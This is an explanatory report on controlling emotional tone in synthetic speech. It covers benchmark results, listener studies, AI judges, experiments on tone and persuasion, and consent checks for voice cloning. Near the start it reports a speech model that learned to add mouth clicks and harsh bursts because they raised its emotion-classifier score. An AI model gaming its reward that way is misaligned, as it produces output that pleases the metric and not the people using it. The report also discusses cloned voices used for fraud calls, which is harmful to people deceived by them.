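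That kind of learning can introduce audible flaws. In *RRPO*, Wang, Gao and colleagues (2025) trained CosyVoice2 to score well on an emotion classifier, and the model began to add mouth clicks and harsh bursts on consonants such as "p" because they raised its score. Twenty listeners rated the result as more emotional than a version with ordinary training (3.65 against 3.52 out of 5) but less natural (3.61 against 3.72). Training with a classifier that was harder to exploit raised the ratings to 3.78 for emotion and 3.81 for naturalness. The experiment adjusted the speech model directly along the classifier's gradient, which finds the classifier's flaws faster than GRPO does, but GRPO can find them too.

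The FlexiVoice listening tests were small. For each task and language, people with experience in speech and audio rated five readings from each model, with at least three ratings per reading. They scored how well each reading conveyed the target emotion compared with a real recording, on a scale from −2 to 2. In English, FlexiVoice scored +0.91 without a sample, +0.89 with a neutral sample and +0.78 with a conflicting one, so on average listeners thought it conveyed the emotion better than the real recordings did. In Chinese, the scores were +0.60, −0.36 and +0.57.

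Chen and colleagues describe the sound quality as consistently higher than the base model's, but their listeners' ratings are mixed. For English with a neutral sample, quality fell from 3.90 to 3.62 out of 5. Real English recordings averaged between 3.16 and 4.26 depending on the task, which suggests how much ratings of five clips can vary. The ratings support the main claim that the emotion is audible to people and not just detectable by a classifier, but they are weak evidence of how large the effect is.

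Word accuracy got slightly worse. Speech recognition software found errors in 5% to 7% of FlexiVoice's English words, compared with 4.5% for the real recordings and under 4% for CosyVoice2. Chen and colleagues attribute the increase over their base model to the recogniser, since such software struggles with emotional speech. That may be right, but they didn't have people transcribe the speech to check. A narration pipeline that checks its audio by transcribing it, as Snell's does, would flag more errors with an expressive voice, even if the words were correct.

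The more complicated instructions come from InstructTTSEval, in which Gemini judges whether speech fits its description. In English, FlexiVoice averaged 79.3, up from 66.4 for its base model and close to the 80.3 of Gemini-pro, a preview of Google's 2.5 generation. The cheaper Gemini-flash scored 88.7 and gpt-4o-mini-tts 68.5. In Chinese, FlexiVoice scored 70.8, up from the base model's 58.4 but well below Gemini-pro's 84.8. The largest English gain was 17.6 points, from 63.6 to 81.2, on instructions that specify acoustic properties, although the paper's text says "over 12".

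Many of these instructions specify the speaker's gender and age, so following them means creating a new voice. A good score shows that FlexiVoice can follow a detailed description, but not that it can do so while copying a particular person's voice. Chen and colleagues tested only the five emotions when they gave FlexiVoice a voice sample to copy.

### Other ways to separate voice and tone

IndexTTS2, from the Chinese video site bilibili, takes one recording for the voice and another for the emotion. Because the second recording also contains somebody's voice, Zhou, Zhou and colleagues, in *IndexTTS2*, have a classifier try to identify the speaker from the emotion signal during training. They reverse the classifier's feedback before it reaches the network that produces the signal, so that this network learns to leave out whatever would reveal the speaker. This stage used 135 hours of emotional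 speech from 361 people.

The separation works well when the user has a suitable recording. In a test with 12 speakers and seven emotions, listeners rated the emotion at 4.22 out of 5, compared with 3.09 for CosyVoice2 and 2.82 without the multi-stage training. IndexTTS2 can also produce speech of a specified length, which is useful for pipelines that fit narration to existing pictures.

Written instructions give narrower control, because a small language model converts them into seven probabilities, for anger, happiness, fear, disgust, sadness, surprise and neutral. The system then blends stored emotion signals in those proportions. "Bitterly amused" can become a mixture of happiness and disgust, but none of the seven categories covers "hurried and slightly hoarse". *E3-System* (2026) also uses two recordings, but it follows written instructions by searching a large library for a clip in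 the style the user describes.

*VoiceSculptor* (Hu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) makes use of the fact that a cloned voice keeps the mood of its sample. One model infers properties such as pitch, speed and age from a description, then generates a recording of a person who doesn't exist, speaking in the right mood. CosyVoice2 then clones that recording. On the Chinese half of InstructTTSEval, the designed recordings scored 67.6 and their clones 67.3, so cloning barely lowered the score.

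This suits a narrator who needs one manner throughout a series. To change the mood, the user has to design a new recording, which may not sound like the same person. Hu and colleagues admit that the same description sometimes gives different results.

VoiceSculptor's reported score is lower than FlexiVoice's 70.8, but small differences between the two papers' scores mean little, because their results for the same model also differ. Both tested a third model, MiMo-Audio, on the Chinese benchmark, and it scored 64.5 in one paper and 70.5 in the other.

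Qwen-Audio-3.0-TTS, released in July 2026, is the closest of the three to a finished product. *Qwen-Audio-3.0-TTS* (Xiang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) describes a model that accepts free-form instructions and 86 new inline tags. It ranked first that month on a public leaderboard where people choose between pairs of voices without knowing which company made them, but its lead over second place was within the margin of error.

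Xiang and colleagues also use GRPO, but with different goals. Their first round rewards correct words, sensible length, variety, natural pauses and dialect, and the second rewards likeness to the speaker and sound quality. They suggest that rewards for following instructions could be added later. For now, their model learns to follow instructions mainly from training examples, so FlexiVoice's elaborate training stages are evidently one option among several.

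They also ran the test that was missing for FlexiVoice, using 440 instructions for cloned voices, half of them in English and many combining several requirements. Qwen-Audio scored 80.5 in English and 78.9 in Chinese, while IndexTTS2 scored 59.4 and 54.4. On free-form English instructions with several requirements, Qwen-Audio scored 76.0 and IndexTTS2 only 37.3, which might be expected because IndexTTS2 reduces every instruction to seven emotions. Gemini again did the scoring. On the complex instructions, it agreed with people about individual criteria only 56.7% of the time, so the ranking is more trustworthy than the scores. In a separate comparison, human judges preferred the new model to its predecessor for following instructions, by 44.8% to 30.9%.

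### A calm sample is enough

In the latest work, Hu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) trained a cloning model from the Qwen3-TTS family to choose a delivery that fits the script, without needing an instruction. *Rethinking Post-Training for Expressive Zero-Shot Text-to-Speech* describes how they began with DPO, using expressive speech from a Gemini model, converted into the voices of 500 speakers, as the preferred answers. They then used a variant of GRPO. In the last stage, the model received a flat sample and learned to match the predictions of a model that had received an expressive sample of the same speaker.

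The model's emotion score on an automatic benchmark rose from 18.5 to 81.2. Twenty listeners compared readings cloned from the same flat samples and preferred the new model to the original by 67.4% to 25.7%.

A copied voice can now express emotions that are absent from the sample. Someone who has lost their voice and has only a dull answering-machine greeting left can sound amused or cross again. An impersonator can also use a calm recording of someone to fake a panicked call from them to a relative. Calm recordings are easy to find in podcasts, lectures and work meetings. Until recently, faking such a call usually required a sample with some panic in it, and recordings of people sobbing or pleading are rare.

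Poor recordings are also less of an obstacle, because Xiang and colleagues trained their decoder to recover clean speech from samples with background noise, echo or telephone distortion, and from recordings of people speaking through masks.

The voice still sounds less like the speaker when the emotion changes. In the November study, listeners' ratings of similarity to the speaker fell from 4.00 to 3.80 out of 5, and an automatic measure for English fell from 0.72 to 0.59. A close relative might notice the difference, but might also attribute it to the crying, since real voices change with strong emotion. That change is also why the graded similarity score failed for FlexiVoice.

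Software also has difficulty distinguishing cloned voices from real ones. FlexiVoice's training partly rewarded passing a speaker verification check, and its clones passed in 95.8% of the English cases with conflicting samples. A bank's voice check would use a different system and might reject more of them.

Permission also becomes more complicated. A narrator who lets a cookery channel clone their voice from a cheerful recording may never have considered that the channel can then make the cloned voice rage, weep or whisper. If their agreement covers only the voice, whoever writes the style instruction chooses the tone.

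Hu, Chen and colleagues ask people not to use VoiceSculptor for unauthorised cloning, impersonation or fraud. They have also published the code and the trained model, so anyone can run it on their own computer, where they cannot enforce the request.

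## The E-VOC study: whether listeners hear the tone that was requested

Most of FlexiVoice's scores came from software, but a style instruction only works if people can hear its effect. For *Do You Hear What I Mean?* (2025), Lin, Chou and colleagues gave style instructions to five speech systems and asked listeners what they heard. The researchers named the resulting dataset E-VOC, for Expressive Voice Control.

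Four of the systems came from research: two sizes of Parler-TTS, PromptTTS++ (a later relative of PromptTTS) and UniAudio, a general audio model. The fifth was OpenAI's gpt-4o-mini-tts. All five read from eight neutral conversations, so the tone had to come from the instruction, not the words. More than 165 native English speakers in the United States gave about 61,000 ratings of 8,640 clips, although the paper's figures for the separate tasks add up to only 125 people.

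### Slightly, very and extremely

Two of the four tasks varied the intensity of the requested emotion. In one, the instructions contained words like "slightly", "very" and "extremely". In the other, they used adjectives of increasing strength, such as satisfied, content, happy, overjoyed and ecstatic. Listeners rated how intense the emotion sounded on a five-point scale.

Only gpt-4o-mini-tts handled both tasks reliably. Listeners heard more emotion with "very" and "extremely" than with "slightly", and their ratings rose steadily from "satisfied" to "ecstatic". The model's loudness, pitch and speed also changed in the requested order. The Parler models varied much less, and PromptTTS++ had almost the same loudness whatever the instruction. With UniAudio, listeners sometimes heard a moderate adjective as more intense than a stronger one. Most of these systems could sound happy or angry but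 could not control the intensity of the emotion.

### Age and emphasis

For the age task, listeners chose between child, teenager, adult, elderly and "unclear". These are their answers for gpt-4o-mini-tts, as rounded percentages of the 180 ratings for each requested age:

| Requested | Heard as child | Heard as teenager | Heard as adult | Heard as elderly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Child | 4% | 28% | 67% | 1% |
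| Teenager | 0% | 26% | 74% | 1% |
| Adult | 0% | 16% | 83% | 1% |
| Elderly | 1% | 6% | 91% | 3% |

When gpt-4o-mini-tts was asked for a speaker of a particular age, only 29% of listeners' answers matched the request. A system that sounded adult every time would have scored 25%. Parler-TTS's larger version did only slightly better. gpt-4o-mini-tts struggles partly because how old a voice sounds depends heavily on timbre, and its set of voices is fixed. A pipeline that needs an elderly narrator should pick or design an elderly voice instead of asking for one in the style instruction.

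In the emphasis task, the instruction named a word to stress, and listeners picked the word that stood out most. For gpt-4o-mini-tts, they picked the named word 26.5% of the time. Random guessing would give about 14%, and no other system did clearly better than chance.

Lin and colleagues mixed in recordings with known answers to check that the listeners were paying attention. Listeners identified the stressed word in only 41% of these recordings and the speaker's age in 59%, so a score of 100% was never realistic, though 26.5% is still poor.

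Lin and colleagues reasonably call gpt-4o-mini-tts the most reliable of the five systems they tested, but it was also the only commercial product among them. They did not test Gemini or ElevenLabs.

### InstructTTSEval's three levels

Most E-VOC instructions changed one thing at a time. *InstructTTSEval*, the source of FlexiVoice's scores on complicated instructions, tests longer requests. Its developers collected 2,000 expressive clips, half in English and half in Chinese, from sources such as films and television. Gemini described each voice under 12 headings, including pitch, speed, accent and personality. GPT-4o then turned each description into two looser kinds of instruction. For a woman who says "No matter what, this will become public", the three instructions are roughly as follows:

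| Level | Instruction | Gemini's agreement with people |
|---|---|---|
| Acoustic parameters | Pitch: high for a woman, rising sharply. Speed: accelerating with panic. Emotion: growing panic (and so on for the other headings) | 87% |
| Free description | A high-pitched female voice that starts normally and climbs under emotional pressure | 79% |
| Role-play | Someone on the phone to emergency responders, anxiously trying to describe an accident | 71% |

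The role-play scene doesn't suit the line very well, because GPT-4o invented it from the description of the voice.

Gemini also evaluates the generated speech, labelling it true or false according to whether it matches the instruction. To check these labels, the developers paired 300 clips with instructions, deliberately mismatching half of the pairs, and compared Gemini's labels with the majority view of three graduate students. Guessing would produce about 50% agreement.

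In the original English results, from June 2025, gpt-4o-mini-tts scored 76.4% on acoustic parameters but 54.8% on role-play. None of the systems could sigh or scream on request in the examples the developers examined. These results are now mainly of historical interest, but one still matters for anyone who uses an AI judge. The cheaper Gemini speech model scored 80.1% on role-play, while the original recordings from which the instructions were derived scored only 67.2%. Some instructions probably no longer matched the recordings, because GPT-4o had no access to the audio. The developers also suggest that the judge may favour output from its own family of models.

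### What an AI judge misses

AI judges are popular because they are cheap. Judging 3,000 English clips for InstructTTSEval cost about $13, whereas Lin and colleagues had to recruit and check a crowd of listeners. There is also evidence that they work. *Audio-Aware Large Language Models as Judges for Speaking Styles* (Chiang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) found that Gemini 2.5 Pro agreed with human judges about as well as the humans agreed with each other.

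Later tests were less encouraging. In *ParaPairAudioBench*, Jeon, Jwa and colleagues (2026) asked AI judges which of two recordings better fitted a request, such as whispering or sounding confused, and allowed them to declare a tie. When both recordings fitted equally well or equally badly, people correctly called a tie 85% of the time, while Gemini 2.5 Flash did so 18% of the time. If asked which of two equally alarmed readings was calmer, Gemini would probably pick one instead of calling a tie.

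Jeon and colleagues also argue that the judges rely too much on the words. Gemini's accuracy on style was 84% when the two recordings had the same words and 37% when they had different ones. Ties probably explain most of this gap too. The published figures are consistent if all the tied pairs had different words. In that case, Gemini was right about 74% of the time when the words differed and one recording was better.

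*RW-Voice-EQ Bench* (Ayllon, Baird and colleagues, 2026) provides better evidence that AI judges need help from the text. It compared seven of them, including Gemini 3.1 Pro, with human ratings of expressive speech. The average correlation was 0.47 across all the expressive tests, but fell to 0.25 without the tests in which the words or an explicit instruction made the right emotion obvious. *Beyond Naturalness* (2026) likewise reports mostly weak correlations for automatic evaluators, including the newer Gemini 3.5 Flash, on qualities such as stress and intonation.

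Hearing an emotion and using it are also separate skills. In *Do Audio Language Models Use Paralinguistic Evidence?*, Miller, Chandra and Saligrama (2026) gave AI judges the same sentence in two tones and asked which reply from a voice assistant suited each one. In some cases a judge could name the speaker's emotion, and could choose the right reply when told the emotion in writing, but still chose wrongly from the audio. Seven students also found the task hard, getting between 54% and 72% right, where guessing gives 50%. The researchers generated the speech with gpt-4o-mini-tts, so its emotions may not always have been obvious.

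Replacing listeners with a model judge also hides their disagreements. On the check recordings for degree words, agreement between Lin and colleagues' listeners was only 0.17 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. If seven listeners in ten hear concern in a flood bulletin and three hear panic, the bulletin's author would want to know about the three, but a true-or-false verdict from one model doesn't show that split.

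InstructTTSEval's prompt for Gemini includes a warning about speech that is not excited, high or loud enough for the description, but none about speech that is too excited, high or loud. An overacted reading might therefore pass.

### Which instructions work in 2026

The *StepAudio 3 Gen Technical Report* (2026) gives newer InstructTTSEval results. Its own model scored highest of those tested, with 77.7% in English and 85.2% in Chinese. The English score is lower than Gemini's best from 2025, but the judge is now Gemini 3.1 Pro, so the difference may be due more to the change of judge than to the speech.

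Chen, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *MINT-Bench*, provide a more detailed picture. Their benchmark, from April 2026, covers ten languages and sorts instructions by type. Gemini 3.1 Pro gives each clip 1, 2 or 3 points for following the instruction. A clip with 3 points can earn one more for sounding natural and another for being expressive. In general, a system's score is

*S* = *p* × mean(*f* + *n* + *e*)

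where *f* is the score for following the instruction, *n* and *e* are the two bonus points, and *p* is the share of clips with acceptably few wrong words. The maximum is 5, and a score near 1 means that almost every attempt failed. These are some of the English results:

| Instruction | Gemini 2.5 Flash | ElevenLabs v3 voice design | Qwen3-TTS | gpt-4o-mini-tts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One quality, such as a cheerful tone | 3.81 | 3.06 | 2.96 | 2.42 |
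| A change, such as uncertainty turning into tension | 3.54 | 2.50 | 1.99 | 2.24 |
| A hidden feeling, such as caring while pretending not to | 3.94 | 3.21 | 2.90 | 2.19 |
| A situation, such as a mother reading a bedtime story | 3.38 | 3.95 | 2.97 | 1.89 |
| A strained voice, as if after a run | 4.08 | 2.08 | 3.29 | 2.71 |
| Hesitation or a slight stutter | 2.55 | 0.89 | 1.20 | 1.30 |

The better systems now follow simple requests fairly well, and Gemini also follows many of the complicated ones. The others still have difficulty changing mood within a passage, and all of them, including Gemini, have difficulty with hesitation. The ranking also depends on the language, with Qwen3-TTS first overall in Chinese.

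gpt-4o-mini-tts, the most reliable system in E-VOC, had the lowest overall English score of the six commercial systems in MINT-Bench. These results don't necessarily conflict. Lin and colleagues compared it mostly with older research systems, and it did best at varying the intensity of emotions. MINT-Bench also includes many requests for a particular age, gender or character, which a model with fixed voices can't do much to satisfy.

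Chen and colleagues checked their judge against native speakers. In English, its scores had a correlation of 0.75 with the average human score, while individual people's scores had a correlation of 0.77 with each other. This comparison makes the judge look closer to human performance than it is, because an average of many people's scores is less erratic than one person's and so easier to match.

Human ratings support Gemini's lead, however. Ayllon and colleagues collected 785,679 ratings of 31 system configurations, and Gemini 3.1 Flash came first for expressiveness, at 3.64 out of 5, and for acting, at 3.97. They work for Hume AI, which sells speech models, but no Hume model came first in any category. They also found that some systems kept a speaker's voice consistent but produced only weak laughter, screams or gasps when they were supposed to perform them. Google and ElevenLabs have since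 released Gemini 3.8 and Eleven v4, which may do better than the models tested in either benchmark.

Control over individual words remains weak. *InstCharVoice* (Nie, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a Chinese model that plans each character's length, loudness, pitch and tone, and the pause after it, before generating its sound. When an instruction called for a particular pause, the model missed by more than one step on a five-step scale in 14% of cases. Three other systems, FireRedTTS3, Qwen3-TTS and CosyVoice 3, missed in 24% to 31% of cases, which is no better than InstCharVoice did without any instruction (23%).

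The test instructions came from the same process as InstCharVoice's training data, which gave it an advantage. In a listening test, 27 people rated how well it followed instructions at 3.60 out of 5, compared with 3.04 to 3.40 for the other systems. They heard only 14 examples from each system, and InstCharVoice's lead over CosyVoice 3 was within the margin of error. InstCharVoice has no explicit control over emotion, so it can't yet replace models that have it.

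### When the tone comes out wrong

Several of the systems in E-VOC produced little difference between "slightly" and "extremely". If an author asks for a "slightly concerned" reading of "The dam may have failed", the narrator could therefore sound much more alarmed than intended.

The narrator could also sound too certain. A newsreader might stress "may", or hesitate before "failed", to show that the news is unconfirmed. Stress and hesitation are among the things speech models do worst. If the model reads the sentence fluently and stresses "failed", the sentence will sound like a confirmed report, even though it still contains the word "may".

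Nobody will catch either mistake unless a person listens to the audio, because the transcript and the style instruction both look right. Generating several takes, as Google Cloud's voice director skill can, does not solve the problem if a model then chooses between them, because it may pick one even when all of them sound too alarmed.

Automatic checks can still narrow down which clips a person needs to listen to. Some of the judges that Miller and colleagues tested did much better when they received both tones together, so a pipeline could generate a neutral reading of the same sentence for comparison. It could also measure loudness, pitch and speed, as Lin and colleagues did, and flag any clip much louder or faster than the rest of the series.

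Such measurements can also help an AI model describe speech. When Nie and colleagues had an audio model describe recordings from the sound and transcript alone, Chinese listeners judged only 36% of the descriptions consistent with the speech. Adding measurements of each character raised the figure to 85%. About one description in seven was still wrong or doubtful, so someone should listen to the sentence about the dam before the pipeline publishes it.

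## A trial of neutral and engaging voices: what tone does to people

A listener who hears that a voice is warm may not trust it, feel better or buy what it recommends. Researchers at MIT's Media Lab and OpenAI ran a four-week trial of how a chatbot's tone of voice affects users. They first reported that voices helped, but later reported no significant effect.

### Four weeks of talking to ChatGPT

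In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned people to use ChatGPT through text, a neutral voice or an engaging voice. They also assigned each person to personal topics, non-personal topics or open-ended conversation, which made nine groups. Of the 2,539 people who enrolled, 981 finished, exchanging more than 300,000 messages.

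The two voices differed in their system prompts, the standing instructions a model receives before a conversation starts. One prompt told ChatGPT to be expressive and enthusiastic, and the other told it to be formal and even-toned. These prompts resemble style instructions, but a chatbot makes up its own sentences, so asking for enthusiasm changes the words as well as the tone. If one group had ended up happier, nobody could have said whether the words or the tone was responsible.

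Participants filled in questionnaires about their loneliness, contact with real people, emotional dependence on the chatbot and problematic use of it. According to OpenAI, the researchers registered their plan in advance and designed the trial to identify cause and effect.

The March 2025 version reported that people who used a voice were less lonely and less dependent than people who typed, but the advantage shrank with heavy use, especially for the neutral voice. OpenAI's companion paper, *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being* (2025), also linked voice to better emotional well-being among people who used the chatbot for the same amount of time.

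However, *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (2025), the revised version of the trial paper, reports no significant effect of text, neutral voice, engaging voice or type of conversation on any of the four outcomes.

The first version already gave reason to doubt that voice had an effect. Only one of its two analyses found a significant effect. That analysis lists 4,896 degrees of freedom, which is roughly the number of independent observations left after fitting the model, but the trial had only 981 people. Five sets of answers from each person would make 4,905, so the analysis may have treated one person's repeated answers as if they came from five different people. This makes chance differences look significant. The other analysis, a type that can allow for repeated answers, found no significant effect.

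Adjusting for time is also a problem, because the researchers assigned the voices at random but people decided for themselves how long to talk. If the engaging voice kept some lonely people talking longer, comparing only people who talked for the same amount of time would mean comparing different kinds of people. Random assignment would then no longer guarantee a fair comparison.

The trial found no significant effect of tone, which is fairly good evidence against a large effect, at least for people who use a chatbot for a few minutes a day. If the 981 people were split evenly, each mode had about 327. By a standard calculation, comparing two groups that size will usually detect a difference of about a fifth of a standard deviation, enough to move an average person past roughly 8% of the others. The trial could easily have missed a smaller effect.

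Time spent with the chatbot predicted outcomes better than its voice did. In the revised paper, people who chose to use the chatbot more had worse outcomes in every condition. In the OpenAI usage data analyzed in the companion paper, the heaviest users also showed more signs of emotional dependence. Heavy use may cause harm, but lonely people may also talk to a chatbot more, and the trial can't distinguish between these explanations. People who trusted the chatbot more, or found it more socially attractive, also tended to be more dependent on it.

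Fewer than two in five of those who enrolled completed the trial, and if people left because they disliked their assigned voice, the remaining groups may not be comparable. Every group used a chatbot, so the trial cannot show whether any of these voices is better than no chatbot. OpenAI has since replaced the model. The voice also answered participants and could respond to their troubles, which an audiobook narrator does not do.

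### A confident voice in a shop

Much of the evidence that tone can change what people do comes from a small study from China. In *The Manipulative Power of Voice Characteristics*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested whether a synthetic voice could work as a "dark pattern", a design that tricks people into doing something they did not intend. Most research on dark patterns is about screen designs, such as a button that shames people for declining an offer.

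Thirty-six people listened to female Mandarin voices that sounded authoritative, overly friendly, emotional, urgent or hesitant, each at two strengths. In a shopping task, the voices were meant to make people buy a particular product or discourage them from returning one. In a question-answering task, they were meant to make people accept false information.

The authoritative voice had the most striking results:

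| Task | Chose the target without the voice | Chose it with the voice | Rise in percentage points | Relative rise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answering questions | 22.7% | 77.3% | 54.6 | 240.5% |
| Shopping | 2.9% | 61.7% | 58.8 | 2,027.6% |

The last figure, from the paper's abstract, is so large mainly because hardly anyone chose the product to begin with. In percentage points, the two effects are about the same size.

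They are still remarkably big. In the question-answering task, the two shares add up to exactly 100%. This may be a coincidence, but it would also happen if they were the shares of people choosing each of two answers to the same question. In that case, the fair comparison would be with the 50% expected from guessing, and the effect would be half as large.

Emotional and friendly voices often worked best at moderate strength, and exaggerated urgency could provoke resistance. Listeners preferred an authoritative voice for facts and a more emotional one for shopping. The effects on trust were mixed, so a voice could change a listener's choice without making them trust it more. Zhang and colleagues say that people often did not notice the manipulation.

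The trial tested 36 people, in one language and with only female voices, so its exact figures deserve little weight. The direction of the effect is still plausible, because a voice that sounds sure of one product may be the only guidance people have when they choose between products they know little about.

### Sad voices, angry voices and the word "AI"

Another experiment in Mandarin found almost the opposite. In *When Machines Speak with Feeling*, a 2025 conference paper, Fan and Liu varied both the speaker's emotion and what listeners believed about the speaker.

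Fan and Liu first checked that people could recognize the emotions. Actors and a speech model called Seed-TTS produced the same 20 neutrally worded sentences, such as "The package will arrive today", in five emotions. The 38 listeners identified the emotion correctly in 72.65% of the synthetic clips and 79.82% of the human ones. Fear was the hardest to identify, and Fan and Liu left it out of the main experiment.

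For that experiment, 53 other people heard short voice messages in an angry, happy, neutral or sad tone. In one message the speaker offered personal advice, and in another asked for a donation. Fan and Liu told 26 of the listeners that every clip was human and 27 that every clip was AI-generated, but both groups heard a mixture of human and AI-generated clips.

The label had a large effect. Listeners who believed the speaker was human rated their trust 1.16 points higher and their empathy 1.25 points higher on a seven-point scale. They also rated their willingness to follow the speaker's advice about 15 points higher on a 100-point scale, and were much more willing to donate.

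Tone had no significant effect on whether people followed advice. It did affect trust and empathy: people trusted happy and neutral voices more than angry ones and felt more empathy for a sad voice. The sad voice raised empathy by about 0.4 points when it was labeled as AI, but the published coefficients suggest that this gain disappeared or even reversed when it was labeled as human.

The null result for tone is only limited evidence that tone has no effect. Fifty-three people are too few to rule out a modest effect, and the paper is inconsistent about whether each of them heard four clips or eight. Each emotion was also used only with particular requests. Listeners heard the appeal for donations in a neutral or an angry voice but never in a sad one, which is the tone a charity would be most likely to try. Fan and Liu made Seed-TTS sound emotional by changing the punctuation and adding interjections,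 and a current model given a style instruction may well produce a more convincing plea.

The two Chinese studies may conflict less than they appear to. Zhang and colleagues gave people several candidates and used tone to favour one, while Fan and Liu's listeners heard a single message and decided whether to go along with it. Tone might influence which of several similar options people choose but do little to persuade them to act at all. Nobody has tested this explanation directly.

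The label result suggests that a dishonest seller may gain more from hiding that a voice is synthetic than from making it sound sincere. Hiding it is often easy. In a study of 75 people described in the Max Planck Society's *How attractive do AI voices sound?*, listeners often mistook synthetic voices for human ones, though on average they found the synthetic voices less attractive. An unlabeled synthetic narrator could therefore receive much of the trust that people give to a human speaker.

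### Spoken forecasts

*Voicing Uncertainty* (2024) comes closer to narration. The researchers gave people uncertain forecasts, presented mainly as speech, mainly as text or as ordinary charts, and asked them to make decisions. The researchers expected faster speech to make people more confident in their decisions.

Speaking rate made no difference on either of the two measures the researchers used. People were slightly more confident with speech than with text, averaging 85.5 against 82.4 on a scale from 50 to 100, but they did not trust the forecasts more. The best statistical model of trust included only how rational each participant's decisions had been, and not the voice.

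An earlier study had found that people trusted spoken forecasts more. The researchers suggest that adding visual information to the speech may have removed the difference, or that their trust question measured something the voice does not affect. If the first explanation is right, an overconfident narrator would be less of a concern in weather videos, because most video narration also comes with pictures and captions.

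The finding is only about speed. An urgent reading of a flood warning is faster, but it is usually also louder, higher-pitched and more tense, and this experiment provides little evidence about the effect of that combination.

### What actors and advertisers already do

Researchers at McGill University asked 20 people to record short anecdotes twice, once in a neutral voice and once in an engaging voice, as if trying to make a good impression. Other volunteers had already sorted the 160 anecdotes into interesting and boring ones, so the researchers could separate the effect of the story from that of the voice. They concluded that an interesting subject may keep a first conversation going, while an engaging voice may matter more for whether the listener wants to meet the speaker again.

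The speakers did this without software, simply because they were asked to sound engaging. A teacher reading to a class also tries to sound engaging, and few people would call that manipulation.

Science Says, which summarises marketing research, describes a study of 6,755 music and 3,966 technology projects on the crowdfunding site Kickstarter. It advises hiring professionals for promotional videos because they tend to have the most persuasive tone already. It says founders who record their own pitches need a lot of practice, and some add emotion in the mistaken belief that it persuades. If this is right, an amateur who types "passionate and excited" into a style field may get a less persuasive advertisement than one who leaves the field empty.

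On this view, style instructions give small charities and one-person businesses something large advertisers have long been able to buy. This benefit is a good reason not to treat tone control as suspect in itself.

### Whether a chosen tone manipulates

Zhang and colleagues give several reasons to think that tricks in synthetic voices differ from tricks on a screen. A trick in the tone of a voice is harder to notice. People also tend to treat speech as social contact, even when it comes from a machine, which makes them less wary. And a speech model can adjust a voice precisely while keeping it natural.

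The first two apply equally to a human salesperson on the phone. The third is newer, and there is plenty of interest in using it. Pias, Huang and colleagues examined whether a voice assistant's tone, age and gender could be "an effective tool to persuade users" who shop online. *Building Trust Through Voice* (2024) proposes that a positive tone makes an assistant more attractive, which in turn makes people trust its recommendations. *The endorsement effectiveness of virtual influencers in nonprofit fundraising* (Song, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) examines whether the voice pitch of computer-generated personalities affects people's willingness to donate. Such research can serve listeners as well as sellers, since a charity has an honest reason to want a voice that isn't unpleasant to hear.

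Much of the disagreement is about what counts as manipulation. Suppose a video says "The sale ends on Friday". An urgent reading is useful to viewers if the video plays on Friday afternoon. If it plays on Monday, the words are still true, but the same urgency misleads viewers by suggesting that they have to decide now, whether an actor or a model reads the line. People who say that nothing has changed are at least right that the fault lies in the mismatch between the tone and the facts, and that human narrators were producing such mismatches long before synthetic voices existed.

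They are less convincing about scale. An actor costs money, records a few takes and can refuse a job, whereas a media pipeline can generate twenty readings of the same sentence, play each to a different group of viewers and keep whichever sells the most. If a breathless reading sells best, the pipeline will use it without anyone having to decide to mislead people. A company could go further and pick a different tone for each listener. Advertisers already test wording and pictures this way, so testing tone would extend an existing practice, but the transcript would not show which tone was used.

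Whether listeners know that someone is selling to them also matters. People expect an advertisement to sound excited and can discount the excitement. They are less likely to discount a calm, authoritative voice in a news summary or an explainer video, where listeners take it as a sign of knowledge. The voice that moved the most people in Zhang and colleagues' study was of this kind. An authoritative narrator may therefore deserve more scrutiny than a weeping one, at least outside fraud calls, where the caller also lies about who is speaking.

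Selectable tone is best seen as an old technique that has become much cheaper and easier to optimise. Whether that makes it more powerful is unknown, because none of the experiments described here let software search for the most persuasive reading. Exaggerated urgency put some listeners off, so such a search might not find a reading that is much more persuasive.

### Narration without a conversation

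The evidence on one-way narration is thin. It supports the claim that tone affects how listeners feel about a speaker. It also gives some support to the idea that a confident voice can sway people's choices between unfamiliar options, though the estimate comes from 36 people and is probably too high. None of it is good evidence that a narrator's tone changes what people believe after an hour of listening, or makes them lonelier or more dependent.

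These experiments mostly used short clips, and none used a whole audiobook, podcast series or documentary. They measured people's intentions more often than what people did afterwards. They also predate Gemini 3.8 and Eleven v4, which offer much finer control than the punctuation and interjections used with Seed-TTS. Finer control could produce larger effects or simply make narration more pleasant.

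A better experiment would use one script and one voice, give each listener a randomly chosen tone, and count real donations or purchases. Every listener would hear the same words, which was not possible in the ChatGPT trial. A pipeline could generate all the versions in minutes, so any company with a large audience could easily run the experiment. Some may already have done so to find out which tone sells best, but they would have little reason to publish the results.

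## How Google and OpenAI check consent before copying a voice

Google and OpenAI ask for permission when someone copies a voice, which must happen before a pipeline can change the copy's tone. Both require a consent recording, in which the owner of the voice agrees aloud to the copying. Software then compares it with the reference recording to judge whether both have the same speaker.

### From a recording to a copied voice

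Google's procedure is shorter than OpenAI's. The customer submits a 30-second sample of the voice and a spoken statement of consent from its owner, either in AI Studio, Google's website for trying out its models, or through the programming interface. Constantin reports that Google's system checks the statement against the speaker in the sample before creating the voice. The customer then receives an identifier to use in narration requests. Customers who don't want Google to store the voice can get a temporary key that they keep themselves and that expires after seven days.

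Google asks for a sample of "your voice or a voice you have the rights to use", according to its announcement, quoted in *Gemini 3.8 TTS Playground* (Willison, 2026). The second option would cover a studio that has bought the rights to an actor's voice, but the actor still has to make the consent recording.

OpenAI copies voices only for "eligible customers", and its guide sends applicants to the sales team without listing the criteria. OpenAI then requires these steps:

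1. The owner of the voice records a fixed sentence in one of 16 languages. The English version begins "I am the owner of this voice" and goes on to let OpenAI make a synthetic model of it. If the speaker departs from the wording, the request fails.
2. The customer uploads this recording and receives an identifier for it.
3. The customer uploads a sample of the voice, at most 60 seconds long, together with the identifier.
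4. OpenAI creates the voice if the speaker in the sample matches the one in the consent recording.

An organisation can have up to 20 of these voices and can use one consent recording for several of them. This is convenient for an actor who wants to try a few different samples, but an actor who recorded consent in January may never hear about another voice the organisation makes in June.

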